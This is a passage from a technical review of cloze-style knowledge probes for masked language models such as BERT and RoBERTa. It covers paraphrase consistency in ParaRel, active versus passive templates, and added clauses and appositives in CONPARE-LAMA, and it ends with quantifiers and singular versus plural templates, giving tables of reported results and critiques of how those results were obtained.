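Elazar and colleagues used candidate sets and measured consistency on the 31 relations where they treated each subject as having only one correct object. For the other seven, such as shared borders, two different answers can both be correct. The figures below are averages over relations, and accuracy refers to LAMA's original template.

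| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | All-template accuracy | Any-template accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common object every time | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% | 23.2% |
| BERT-base | 45.8% | 58.5% | 27.0% | 63.0% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% | 65.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% | 60.1% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% | 58.8% |

The first row shows why consistency should be reported with accuracy. A program that always gives the most common answer is perfectly consistent but has no information about individual subjects.

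The gap between any-template and all-template accuracy for BERT-large is about 36 points, meaning that whether it was right depended on the template for about 36% of the facts. Newer models have a milder form of this problem. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Question, Different Answers* that rewording factual and mathematical questions usually changed overall accuracy only a little, but models switched between right and wrong answers on up to 23% of the questions.

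BERT-large was more consistent on facts it got right at least once (65.2%) than on facts it never got right (48.1%). Relations with higher accuracy also tended to have higher consistency, with a correlation of 0.82. This fits the idea that a model that has learned a fact well gives the same answer when the prompt is reworded, but having few plausible answers to a relation would also raise both scores.

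BERT-large's consistency varied widely across relations, with a standard deviation of 23 points. It was 92% for "capital of" and 44% for "owned by". The example of a voice change in the table of rewordings comes from "owned by", but that relation's low score covers all its templates, so it doesn't show that voice was the cause.

The amount of training text also affected consistency, but more text did not always raise it. RoBERTa models trained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words or word fragments had a consistency of 29.8%, 31.5% and 50.6%. A smaller model trained on 1 million had a consistency of 37.1%, higher than the models trained on 10 million and 100 million, but its accuracy was just 11.2%.

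### When only the syntax differs

To separate grammar from vocabulary, Elazar and colleagues ran a parser on every template and recorded the chain of links from subject to object (the dependency path). They treated two templates as having the same syntax if their paths were identical. They calculated consistency for pairs with the same vocabulary but different syntax, and for pairs in which both were the same.

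| Model | Same syntax and vocabulary | Only syntax differs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 76.3% (± 22.6) | 67.9% (± 30.3) |
| BERT-large | 78.7% (± 14.7) | 67.5% (± 30.2) |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.3% (± 6.8) | 69.7% (± 19.2) |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 67.3% (± 17.1) | 51.7% (± 26.0) |

The numbers in brackets are standard deviations. BERT-large's standard deviation of 30 points is almost three times the gap between its two averages. All seven models were less consistent when the syntax differed, which makes the direction of the result more credible. But they were all tested on the same templates, so an unusual template or relation could have affected all the results.

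Neither column isolates the effect of voice. The right-hand column mixes changes of voice with other grammatical changes, such as turning a full sentence into a descriptive phrase. The left-hand column covers template pairs with the same path and vocabulary, whose remaining differences the researchers describe as word order and tense. The two columns also use different sets of template pairs, so differences in the relations they cover may explain part of the gap.

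In one published example, BERT-large wrongly predicted Microsoft for Yahoo! Messenger with both the passive "[X], a product developed by [Y]" and the active "[Y], that developed [X]", although the gap moved from the end to the beginning. By contrast, its answer for iCloud changed from Google with "[X], created by [Y]" to Sony with "[X] was created by [Y]", although both templates are passive and have the gap at the end. These examples show that changing the voice need not alter the answer and that a smaller edit can, but they don't show how often either happens.

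### What happens at the gap

Elazar and colleagues also examined the vectors from which BERT-large predicts the missing word. They filled the templates with different subjects, took the last-layer vector at the gap in each sentence, and clustered the vectors by similarity. The clusters mostly followed the template. If the vectors mainly represented knowledge about the subject, the sentences about Albania would have clustered together, whatever their wording.

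The evidence doesn't support the idea that BERT gives inconsistent answers because its vectors group by template. The vectors for the capital relation also mostly grouped by template, yet BERT-large was 92% consistent on "capital of". Across relations, the strength of the grouping had almost no correlation with consistency for most models. A vector contains a lot of information that doesn't affect which word the model ranks first, perhaps including the position of the gap and the words next to it. Active and passive probes can therefore have very different vectors and still produce the same answer.

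The researchers then tried to make BERT-base more consistent through further training. For each pair of templates, they compared the two probability distributions over the candidate set and penalised the model for differences:

L = λ Σ [D(Qₙ‖Qₘ) + D(Qₘ‖Qₙ)] + L_MLM

Qₙ and Qₘ are the distributions the model produces with templates n and m, and the sum runs over all pairs of templates for the relation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. L_MLM is the usual penalty for failing to predict a masked word, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

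Training used only three relations (original language, named after and original network), and the test used 25 others.

| Version of BERT-base | Accuracy | Consistency | All-template accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| With both parts of the loss | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Masked-word training only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Consistency training only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |

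Consistency rose by 5.8 points on relations not used in training, so the model learned something more general than a few pairs of phrases. But almost half of this gain appeared when the model only practised filling gaps in the templates, without the consistency penalty. With the consistency penalty alone, the model gave matching answers much more often, but its accuracy fell below the 24.4% it would have scored by always choosing the most common object. The improved model also did no better than ordinary BERT on reworded questions after the researchers trained both to answer questions about a passage.

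### Word order and tense without a change of voice

When a relation is symmetric, such as sharing a border, a template can reverse the word order and keep the verb active. BERT-large answered "Greece" to "Albania shares border with [MASK]", but "Kosovo" to "[MASK] shares the border with Albania". Both answers are correct, so they don't contradict each other. With "[MASK] borders with Albania", it answered "Turkey", which is wrong.

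Moving the gap also affects other kinds of task. *Do prompt positions really matter?* (2023) tested masked models on text classification with few training examples and prompts that contained only the text and a gap. On single-sentence tasks, the models generally did better when the text came before the gap. This suggests that position can matter by itself, but the models were trained for the task, and the answers were category labels rather than facts.

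Changing a template's tense keeps the word order but can change the fact being tested. Bonn was the capital of West Germany, for example, but the same statement in the present tense is false. Templates about ownership, employment and sports teams can also have different correct answers in the two tenses. For a finished event such as a product's creation, the tenses mean nearly the same thing, yet Jiang and colleagues found a 10-point difference between "was created in" and "is created in". ParaRel has no separate score for tense.

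In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) compared tense and voice in a more controlled way, but with instructions to larger left-to-right models. They wrote matching prompts such as "Do you find this movie review positive?" and "Did you find this movie review positive?", and ran each prompt on 500 examples per dataset. No tense was best overall. OPT-IML 30B, a model trained to follow instructions, classified film reviews with about 96% accuracy when the prompts were in the past or future tense and 90% when they were in the present. On two question-answering datasets, tense changed accuracy by less than 2.5 points.

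Voice had no consistent effect either. For LLaMA 30B, passive prompts raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 67.6% to 73.9% but lowered it on science questions from 75.8% to 73.0%. The results did not generally support an idea the researchers had considered, that active prompts would work better because active sentences are more common in English.

### Experiments that change only the voice

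Few experiments change only the voice of a probe, and the closest ones do not test masked facts. In *Dissecting Paraphrases*, for example, Linzbach, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) controlled the syntax of 34 million LAMA-style probes but compared ways of adding information rather than active and passive versions.

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, come closest to testing the effect of voice. They compared active and passive sentences about everyday events, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop was bought by the teacher". For BERT-large, they scored each sentence by summing its tokens' log probabilities. The scores for the two voices had a correlation of 0.93, close to the 0.96 for human plausibility ratings. When the researchers instead replaced the main words with near synonyms, as in "The instructor purchased the computer",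 the correlation between the original and reworded sentences was 0.27 for BERT-large and 0.90 for human ratings.

Another result in the same study weakens this evidence that BERT handles voice much better than vocabulary. When the roles were swapped in sentences about two people, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", the scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.95, even though the events are different. BERT's sentence scores depended largely on the individual words. Active and passive versions share most of their words, so their scores should correlate highly whether or not the model understood that they describe the same event.

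A better comparison is how often the model scored the plausible event above the implausible one. BERT did so for 95% of the active sentences with one person and one object, and for 77% of those with two people or animals. The models' results for passive sentences were similar. Changing the voice shifted BERT's raw scores more than swapping the roles of two people did. But a cloze probe compares candidates within the same sentence, so a shift that affects them all equally would not change the answer.

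An experiment with invented words helps to explain what BERT has learned about the passive. In *Do Language Models Learn Position-Role Mappings?*, Petty, Wilson and Frank (2022) taught BERT the nouns "thax", for things that people give, and "ricket", for those who receive them. They used a handful of active sentences, such as "I gave the teacher a thax", and changed nothing else in the model. In passive sentences such as "A [MASK] was given the [MASK]", BERT then gave the correct noun the higher probability in each gap every time.

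*How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* (2023) used an invented verb instead. After training on active sentences of the form "The [subject] has always blorked the [object]", most of the BERT models scored below chance on passive sentences. They tended to swap the two nouns.

These results suggest that BERT can relate the active and passive forms of a familiar verb, even with new nouns, but can't work out the passive of a new verb from its active form. "Develop", "own" and "produce" are all familiar verbs, so if BERT correctly names a product's developer in one voice but not the other, an inability to handle the passive is unlikely to be the reason. More likely, the names and the phrase appeared together more often in one form in the training text.

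In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) isolated the effect of voice in newer models, but they tested opinions rather than facts. They asked four models to rate their agreement with political statements from 1 to 7. Changing the voice typically moved the answer by 0.4 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. Rewriting the statement with "It is … that" moved it further in all four models, by 0.6 to 1.2 points. Some of the passives were awkward, such as "Vaccination certificate should be able to be requested by organizers", so part of the effect may come from unnatural phrasing.

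### Verbs that resist the passive

The same problem would affect factual probes, because some English verbs sound wrong in the passive. For example, "The meeting lasted one hour" becomes "One hour was lasted by the meeting." In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, Leong and Linzen (2024) asked English speakers to rate active and passive sentences with 28 verbs on a scale from 0 to 100. Active sentences averaged 88.5 and passive ones 66.4. The gap is larger than it would be for a typical set of verbs, because they had chosen 18 of the 28 for their resistance to the passive.

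A language model trained on 100 million words closely matched people's judgments of how acceptable passive sentences were, with a correlation of 0.9. The researchers altered the training text and found two separate causes of lower acceptability. A verb became less acceptable in the passive if the text rarely used it that way compared with the active. It also mattered whether the verb's usual objects were things that an action affects. For example, a meeting that lasts an hour doesn't change the hour.

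Changing "Birds have [MASK]" to "[MASK] are had by birds" would test how the model handles strange English. Many other relations have no passive, because their templates use verbs without an object ("[X] died in [Y]") or no verb except "is" ("[X] is the capital of [Y]"). A fair test of voice can only use relations whose verbs work well in both forms, such as "develop", "own", "produce" and "discover".

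### A test that would settle the question

The simplest test would compare "[X] was developed by [MASK]" with "[MASK] developed [X]" over many facts, with the same verb, tense and candidate set. The public repository for *ParaRel* stores the templates for each relation in a separate file, so researchers could begin with the active and passive pairs already there. But voice and gap position change together in these pairs. Separating them takes four sentences:

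| | Gap first | Gap last |
|---|---|---|
| Active | [MASK] is the company that developed iCloud. | The company that developed iCloud is [MASK]. |
| Passive | [MASK] is the company that iCloud was developed by. | The company that iCloud was developed by is [MASK]. |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of voice, and comparing the columns the effect of position. All four sentences contain the word "company", so the expected answer is the same type in each. The passive versions are clumsier, and human ratings would show whether they are too clumsy to use. Another probe, "iCloud developed [MASK]", would show whether a model predicts "Apple" because the name is associated with "iCloud", regardless of what the sentence says.

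Average accuracy can understate the effect of voice, because gains on some facts can cancel out losses on others. Suppose that, out of 1,000 facts, a model gets 80 right only in the active and 50 right only in the passive. Accuracy differs by 3 percentage points, but the result depends on voice for 130 facts. McNemar's test, which uses only those 130 facts, gives (80 − 50)² / (80 + 50) = 6.9. This is above the usual threshold of 3.84, so a difference this large would be unlikely if neither voice had an advantage. Replacing "developed" with "created" in the same voice and counting the switches would also show whether changing the voice matters more than substituting an ordinary synonym.

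The test would need many relations as well as many facts. If results varied between relations as much as they did for BERT-large in ParaRel's syntax test, an average over ten relations would have a standard error of almost 10 points, enough to hide a moderate effect. Calculating the difference between the voices within each relation before averaging would probably reduce this error, because relations that are hard in one voice are likely to be hard in the other.

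## Added clauses and appositives

A tester can add a clause or an appositive (a noun phrase placed beside another to describe it) to a template without changing the correct answer. For example, "Paris is the capital of [MASK]" becomes "Paris is a city and is the capital of [MASK]" with an added clause, or "The city Paris is the capital of [MASK]" with an appositive.

Adding a clause or appositive gives the model more information and also makes the grammar more complicated. If the score changes, either could be the cause, and ParaRel's syntax test can't separate the two effects because it grouped many grammatical changes together.

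### A first attempt with hand-written sentences

Linzbach, Tressel and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding Prompt Syntax*, took LAMA's templates for the 41 T-REx relations and wrote three longer versions of each by hand: a compound sentence, which joins two main clauses; a complex sentence, which attaches a dependent clause to a main clause; and a compound-complex sentence, which does both. The case-sensitive version of BERT-large scored 30.2% with LAMA's simple sentences, 16.3% with compound sentences, 17.0% with complex ones and 18.0% with compound-complex ones. BERT-base scored 28.2% with the simple sentences and between 12.4% and 15.8% with the longer ones. The researchers concluded that simple prompts are generally the better choice.

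The templates differ in more than sentence type, however, as the ones for capitals show:

| Sentence type | Template |
|---|---|
| Simple | The capital of [X] is [Y]. |
| Compound | [X] is a country and it's capital is [Y]. |
| Complex | [X] is the country, who's capital is [Y]. |
| Compound-complex | [Y] is a city and it is the city that is the capital of [X]. |

Two of the longer templates contain spelling mistakes ("it's" and "who's"). The last one moves the gap to the beginning and gives the type of the answer, while the other two give the type of the subject. For diplomatic relations, the complex and compound-complex templates are identical. The simple templates also had an advantage because Petroni and colleagues had already tested and improved them.

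The size of the loss depended on the relation. On the two relations that pair each subject with its own object, BERT-large scored 70.7% with simple sentences, 69.5% with compound ones and 67.6% with complex ones, so the spelling mistakes seem to have done little harm there. Only the compound-complex templates caused a large drop, to 58.2%. On relations where many subjects share an object, such as native language, the score fell from 35.1% with simple sentences to 20.0% or less with every longer type. A capital is closely associated with one country, so the link between the two names may be enough to produce the answer even in a clumsy sentence.

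The lowercase versions of BERT scored below 4% on every sentence type. This is probably a scoring problem, since a model with a lowercase vocabulary can't produce "Paris" with a capital letter.

In a 2023 position paper from the same group, *Towards syntax-aware pretraining and prompt engineering for knowledge retrieval*, Dietze, Jabeen and colleagues called for probes that isolate the effect of syntax, and for training texts in which researchers can control both the information and the grammar. The group published such a probe, CONPARE-LAMA, in 2024.

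### The design of CONPARE-LAMA

Linzbach and colleagues wrote one short core sentence for each of 60 relations, 41 from T-REx, 3 from Google-RE and 16 from ConceptNet. Every core sentence gives the subject first, then the relation, then the object. For example, LAMA's "The native language of [X] is [Y]" became "[X] natively speaks [Y]". They kept each core sentence the same and varied what they added to it.

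The additions give the type of the subject or the object. Domain information is the subject's type, such as "city" for Paris. Range information is the object's type, such as "country" for France. Each can appear as a clause or as an appositive:

| Information added | As a clause | As an appositive |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's type (domain) | Paris is a city and is the capital of [MASK]. | The city Paris is the capital of [MASK]. |
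| Object's type (range) | Paris is the capital of [MASK], which is a country. | Paris is the capital of the country [MASK]. |
| Both | Paris is a city and is the capital of [MASK], which is a country. | The city Paris is the capital of the country [MASK]. |

Including the plain sentence, there are seven forms per relation. Comparing the two columns shows the effect of syntax for the same kind of information, and comparing the rows shows the effect of the kind of information.

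For the T-REx and Google-RE relations, the types come mainly from Wikidata, which lists the kinds of subject and object that each relation allows. These lists are broad, and the permitted subjects for "capital" include geographic regions and fictional planets. A T-REx relation has about 12 subject types and 8 object types on average, and the probe includes every combination, so a typical fact produces 1 + 2 × 12 + 2 × 8 + 2 × 12 × 8 = 233 prompts. At that rate, the 29,523 T-REx facts produce nearly 7 million prompts, which matches the reported size of the T-REx part of the 34-million-prompt probe.

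### Accuracy with each addition

The researchers tested the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and LUKE. LUKE extends RoBERTa with a mechanism for named entities, but here all three models received plain text with no entities marked. The table gives P@1 on the T-REx facts.

| Sentence | BERT | RoBERTa | LUKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.9% | 20.7% | 23.2% |
| Subject's type, clause | 33.6% | 28.6% | 29.8% |
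| Subject's type, appositive | 32.1% | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Object's type, clause | 36.5% | 34.0% | 34.8% |
| Object's type, appositive | 26.3% | 25.7% | 23.4% |

For the subject's type, the clause and the appositive scored less than 2 points apart in each model. For the object's type, the clause beat the appositive by 8 to 11 points. With that appositive, BERT scored slightly below its result on the plain sentence, LUKE scored about the same as on the plain sentence, and RoBERTa gained 5 points.

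BERT led RoBERTa by 7 points on the plain sentence, but the three models scored within 3 points of each other when the sentence included a clause giving the object's type. Comparing the models only on plain sentences would have exaggerated BERT's advantage.

BERT's loss with the object-type appositive came entirely from relations where a subject can have several objects. On those relations, it scored 25.2% with the plain sentence, 34.9% with the clause and 18.7% with the appositive. On the other T-REx relations, it scored higher with the appositive than with the plain sentence. RoBERTa and LUKE showed the same pattern.

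Clauses didn't always score higher than appositives. On the two relations that pair each subject with its own object, RoBERTa scored 61.0% with the subject's type as an appositive and 52.4% with it as a clause. LUKE also scored higher with the appositive, but BERT scored higher with the clause. These figures cover only 651 facts, so they are weaker evidence than the totals.

For places of death in Google-RE, RoBERTa scored 0.6% with the plain sentence, 15.9% when a clause gave the object's type and 15.1% when an appositive did. Adding the subject's type barely improved the score. The object's type probably helped so much because RoBERTa had been predicting the wrong kind of word, such as a year, until the sentence specified a place. The added type works like a weak candidate set, because it makes some kinds of answer less likely without excluding them.

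On ConceptNet, the object-type appositive cut BERT's accuracy from 2.3% with the plain sentence to 0.8%, while the clause raised it to 5.0%. The pattern "the country [MASK]" suits names, but ConceptNet's answers are mostly ordinary words, and few people would write "Birds have the body part wings". The plain score is also far below the 19.2% that BERT-large achieved on LAMA's original ConceptNet sentences. BERT-large is a bigger model, but much of the difference probably comes from the templates. CONPARE-LAMA replaced LAMA's fact-specific sentences, such as "The world today is getting more and more [MASK]", with general ones, such as "[X] can be described as [MASK]". Using one scheme for every fact makes the comparison cleaner, but it can remove most of the context that pointed to the answer.

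### Choosing the type with the gold answer

The accuracy figures have a serious weakness because they come from a method that a user couldn't apply without already knowing the answer. For each fact, the researchers tried every type on the list and kept the one that gave the gold answer its highest probability, a method they call Quality Completion.

The method inflates the scores of the longer sentences. With about 12 subject types or 8 object types to choose from, a longer sentence had many attempts at each fact, while the plain sentence had one. The result is close to any-template accuracy, with the types in place of templates. (It can be slightly lower, because the type that makes the gold answer most probable is not always one that puts it in first place.)

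The choice can also give away part of the answer. If a list includes both "country" and "European country", the method tends to pick "European country" when the answer is France and avoid it when the answer is Japan. The prompt then hints at the individual fact as well as the relation.

An alternative method, Confidence Completion, keeps the type for which the model gives its top-ranked word the highest probability. It doesn't need the gold answer, but the accuracy figures above don't use this method.

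The selection affects some comparisons more than others:

- **Plain sentence against longer sentence.** This comparison is unfair to the plain sentence. BERT's rise from 27.9% to 36.5% doesn't show how much a tester would gain by adding "which is a country" to every probe about capitals.
- **Clause against appositive.** Both had the same list of types and the same number of attempts, so this comparison is much safer. But the researchers chose the best type for each prompt separately, so the clause and the appositive for one fact could contain different types.
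- **Subject's type against object's type.** The object lists are shorter on average, yet the object's type brought the larger gain in clauses. The number of attempts therefore can't explain its advantage, although object types may give away more about the answer.

BERT did worse with the object-type appositive than with the plain sentence, even though the selection gave it the best available type for each fact. It would probably have done even worse with types chosen in advance.

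The selection may partly explain why the group's two studies found opposite effects. In 2023, Linzbach and colleagues used one hand-written sentence of each type and found that longer sentences cut BERT's accuracy roughly in half. In 2024, the longer sentences mostly raised it. The later study had better-matched sentences, but it also used the gold answer to choose their content, and the published results don't show how much each change contributed. A fairer test would choose one type per relation using a separate set of facts, as Jiang and colleagues did with whole templates, and then use it for every test fact.

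CONPARE-LAMA also lacks a control sentence with an uninformative addition of the same length. Such a control would show whether the type itself helps or whether almost any extra clause would change the result. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 left-to-right models on prompts that contradicted a memorised fact. They found that semantically unrelated prose could have an effect similar to that of coherent supporting text, so this is worth checking.

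### Facts that a longer sentence loses

Linzbach and colleagues checked whether the gains in accuracy hid losses on individual facts. They took the T-REx facts that each model answered correctly with the plain sentence and counted how many it still got right with the longer sentences.

| Share of facts still correct | BERT | RoBERTa | LUKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all three clause versions | 79% | 80% | 78% |
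| In all three appositive versions | 51% | 54% | 51% |
| With both types, as clauses | 85% | 86% | 86% |
| With both types, as appositives | 58% | 62% | 62% |

RoBERTa answered 6,105 facts correctly with the plain sentence. It still answered 4,891 of these correctly in all three clause versions and 3,281 in all three appositive versions. It therefore missed nearly half of the 6,105 facts in at least one appositive version, although each appositive with a single type raised its overall accuracy.

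The models predicted some facts correctly with the plain sentence but with none of the three longer versions. For RoBERTa, this happened with 194 facts when the longer versions added clauses and 407 when they added appositives. The difference was similar for LUKE (256 and 529) but smaller for BERT (368 and 476).

These losses are more convincing than the gains in accuracy. Using the gold answer to choose types should help a model keep the facts it already had right, so that choice can't easily explain the failures. If the types were chosen in advance, the model would probably lose even more of those facts.

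The researchers also tested whether the models could use both types of information together. They set a range for the expected score from the results on single-type sentences. The bottom is the score from taking whichever of the two answers the model gave with more confidence. The top is the score from taking the answer to whichever sentence led the model to give the gold word a higher probability. A model that combines the information well should score within this range. RoBERTa did so reliably with clauses, but not all the models did, and they fell short more often with appositives. Adding a second helpful type can therefore produce a worse result than using one.

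### Uncertainty about the answer

A longer sentence can also change how widely a model spreads its probability over different words. Linzbach and colleagues measured this spread with entropy:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

Here p(w) is the probability of word w, and the sum runs over the possible answers. The entropy is 3 bits if a model divides its probability equally among eight words, and zero if it puts all its probability on one word.

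The researchers tested T-REx facts for which the gold answer was among the model's top ten predictions with the plain sentence. They reasoned that a model that roughly knows a fact should become more certain when it receives more information. As they added information, entropy fell with clauses whose types they chose using the gold answer, but rose with appositives, whichever method they used to choose the types.

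The fall in entropy with added clauses is partly a result of the method, because picking the type that makes one word most probable tends to concentrate the distribution. The rise with appositives is harder to attribute to the method, because the same selection should have lowered entropy there too. Neither result measures accuracy, since a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer.

### Why appositives did worse

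Linzbach and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from what appositives mean, how rare they are in the training text, or how far some of them separate the relation from the gap.

The explanation from meaning relies on a distinction between the main point of a sentence and a side comment. In "Ames, the former spy, is now behind bars", the main point is that Ames is in prison, and the appositive adds a side comment of the kind linguists call a conventional implicature. Linzbach and colleagues suggest that models may make less use of information in this form than of information the sentence asserts directly.

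This explanation doesn't fit the probe sentences very well. Potts (2005), in *A preliminary case for conventional implicatures*, groups relative clauses set off by commas with appositives, giving the example "Ames, who stole from the FBI, is now behind bars". The clause in "Paris is the capital of [MASK], which is a country" is the same kind of side comment, yet it gave the best results. His example of an appositive also has commas around it, while "the city Paris" has none and works more like a single name.

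The models may well represent the difference between main points and side comments. *No, they did not* (2022) trained a classifier to tell from a word's vector whether the word belonged to the main clause or to a relative clause between commas. The classifier was 99.9% accurate for BERT and 100% for RoBERTa, but it could have relied on commas and words like "who". Even if the models do represent the difference, this may not make them recall facts less well.

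Rarity is a more plausible explanation, but CONPARE-LAMA can't test it because all three models had finished training. We also don't know which of the probe's sentences are rarer. Appositives may be less common than clauses in general, but "Paris is a city and is the capital of France" is an unusual sentence too.

The sentence forms used in training can greatly affect a model's ability to retrieve facts. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) taught models a set of facts as plain statements, then requested them in forms that the training text had not used. When the text contained only statements, the models gave the exact answer to list-style requests 0% of the time. The score rose to 38% when 5% of the target facts, none of them used in the test, appeared in other request forms, but to only 0.3% when paraphrased statements were added instead. The models had learned the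 tested facts from statements in every case, so the added request forms improved retrieval. However, the experiment compared statements with requests, and both the clauses and the appositives in CONPARE-LAMA are statements.

The distance between the relation and the gap fits the accuracy figures best. When the probe adds the subject's type, the words "is the capital of [MASK]" stay together in both the clause and the appositive forms, and the scores differ by less than 2 points. When it adds the object's type, the clause comes after the gap and leaves those words together, but the appositive inserts "the country" between the relation and the gap, and the difference grows to between 8 and 11 points. The appositive also changes the word before the gap from "of" to "country", which could lead a model to predict "itself" instead of a name.

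The design can't confirm this explanation, because every object-type appositive comes before the gap and every object-type clause comes after it. Testing "Paris is the capital of [MASK], a country" would separate position from syntax, because it puts an appositive after the gap and differs from the clause version only by leaving out "which is". If it scored about as well as the clause, the position of the type would explain most of the difference. If it scored as badly as "the capital of the country [MASK]", the appositive itself would be the more likely cause.

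## Quantifiers, articles, number and negation

The smallest rewordings change only a short word, such as "an", "all" or "not", or add a plural ending. Some keep the same general claim, as with "A robin is a bird" and "Robins are birds", so a model that can complete one should be able to complete the other. Adding "not" reverses the claim, so the original answer becomes false.

| Change | Example | What should happen to the answer |
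|---|---|---|
| Number | A robin is a [MASK] → Robins are [MASK] | It stays the same, apart from the plural form |
| Article | A hammer is a [MASK] → A hammer is an [MASK] | It should still be true, but must start with a vowel sound |
| Quantifier | Some apples are [MASK] → All apples are [MASK] | "Red" drops out, because some apples are green |
| Negation | A robin is a [MASK] → A robin is not a [MASK] | Every correct answer becomes wrong |

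A model should score high on consistency when two templates differ only in grammatical number, but low when one of them adds "not". A model that ignored all small words would pass the number test and fail the negation test, so either result alone is not very informative.

### Eleven templates for the properties of nouns

Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021), in *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, tested whether BERT could name typical properties of everyday things. They used as gold answers the single-adjective features from an earlier psychology study, in which 725 people listed features of 541 living and non-living things. This left 509 nouns with about three adjectives each.

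Eight of their eleven templates combine a singular or plural noun with "is", "is usually", "is generally" or "can be". The other three put "most", "all" or "some" before a plural noun, as in "most balloons are [MASK]". A noun counted as a success if the model's top predictions included at least one of the adjectives listed for it.

BERT-large did best with "most", which brought a listed adjective into its top ten for 287 nouns (56.4%). BERT-base did best with "balloons are usually [MASK]", which succeeded for only 222 nouns (43.6%). Singular templates generally did worse. Two of them, "a balloon is usually [MASK]" and "a balloon can be [MASK]", did worse than a baseline that lists the words that most often precede the noun in a large text collection. BERT tended to complete "can be" with a past participle, which may explain part of that template's low score.

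The plural templates did better even though BERT did slightly worse, with some templates, on nouns that its tokenizer splits into fragments. It splits about 56% of the plural nouns, compared with 28% of the singular ones.

The success of templates with "most" doesn't show that BERT understands the word, because the list of gold answers was the same for every template. "Friendly" would count as correct after both "all dolphins are" and "some dolphins are", although only the second statement is true.

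The lists also miss many good answers. For "mittens are generally [MASK]", BERT predicted colours and words such as "thick", while the listed adjectives were "knitted" and "colourful". "Deadly" did not count as correct for a bomb because the list had "lethal" instead. Two linguistics postgraduates checked BERT-large's answers to the "most" template for 90 nouns. Only 15 of its 90 first answers were on the lists, but both annotators accepted 39 of the 90.

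Agreement between the two human annotators over all the predictions was only fair (a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). One accepted 57 of the 90 first answers and the other accepted 45. Their check also covered only one template, so we don't know whether the ranking of the eleven templates would hold under human judgment. It might not, since Hanna and Mareček's check by hand reversed the order of two hypernymy templates.

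### Masking the quantifier

Apidianaki and Garí Soler tested quantifiers more directly by masking the quantifier and giving BERT the noun and its property, in sentences like "[MASK] bananas are healthy" and "[MASK] apples are red". Three English speakers had already chosen the best quantifier for each noun-adjective pair from "no", "few", "some", "most" and "all". They used 788 pairs labelled mainly "all", such as healthy bananas, and 808 pairs with weaker labels, such as red apples (one "most" and two "some").

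The table gives each quantifier's mean reciprocal rank for BERT-large, which is the average of 1 divided by the word's position in the ranking. A word that always came first would score 1, and a word that always came fifth would score 0.2.

| Quantifier | Properties of all or nearly all | Properties of only some |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.220 | 0.221 |
| most | 0.235 | 0.196 |
| some | 0.201 | 0.166 |

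BERT did not separate the two groups. It scored "all" the same in both columns instead of higher in the left, and it scored "some" higher in the left column instead of the right.

Comparing the two words directly gives a similar result, with BERT ranking "all" above "some" more often where "all" was wrong. When both words were in BERT-large's top ten, "all" ranked higher for 55% of the properties that apply to nearly everything and about 67% of those that apply only to some. The figures for BERT-base were 56% and 66%.

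One weakness of this test is that the gap doesn't have to contain a quantifier. "The apples are red" is good English, and "the" was BERT-large's first choice in 74% of the sentences in one group and 80% in the other. The quantifiers often received probabilities close to zero, and their ranking mostly matched how common they are in general text. A tester could get a cleaner result by using a sentence in which "the" doesn't fit.

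BERT does seem to hold some information about which properties are typical. When the researchers trained it to make this distinction from pairs of sentences with and without the adjective, it was right about 70% of the time on adjectives absent from its training examples, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### Why plurals helped in one study and hurt in another

Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, found the opposite effect of number for hypernyms. They tested BERT on 576 nouns that have only one meaning in the dictionary database WordNet, with nine categories to choose from: bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower and vegetable. Its accuracy was 67.5% with "A robin is a [MASK]" and 44.1% with "Robins are [MASK]", where the candidates were also plural. In the plural, for example, it answered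 that cars are trees.

BERT gave the right hypernym in both the singular and plural forms for 36.6% of the nouns, in only the singular for 30.9%, in only the plural for 7.4%, and in neither for 25%. A tester who used only the singular template would credit BERT with nearly twice as many hypernyms as one who required correct answers in both forms.

Ravichander and colleagues also ran a control that helps explain the drop. They removed the words that express the relation and gave BERT only the noun and the gap.

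| Method | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, full sentence | 67.5% | 44.1% |
| BERT, noun and gap only | 30.6% | 39.8% |
| word2vec, closest category | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Most common category every time | 22.9% | 22.9% |

(Word2vec, like fastText, gives each word one fixed vector.)

Given only the noun and the gap, BERT did better with plural nouns than with singular ones, so the plural noun alone is not the problem. Adding "is a" raised accuracy by 37 points, but adding "are" raised it by only 4. With the full plural sentence, BERT did worse than word2vec, which doesn't use the sentence.

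This suggests an explanation that fits both studies. After "A robin is a", the next word is likely to be a noun or a word that describes one, which suits a test of categories. After "Robins are", an adjective or a participle is more likely, as in "Robins are common", though a category name is possible. The candidate list prevents BERT from answering "common", but the sentence still doesn't read as a definition. In the property test, the gold answers are adjectives, which fit naturally after "are".

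Switching from singular to plural also changes more in the hypernym probes than in the property probes. The gold answer for a property stays "red", but the hypernym answer changes from "bird" to "birds" and the article before the gap disappears. How common the sentences are may also matter, since "apples are red" appears about three times as often as "an apple is red" in Google's counts.

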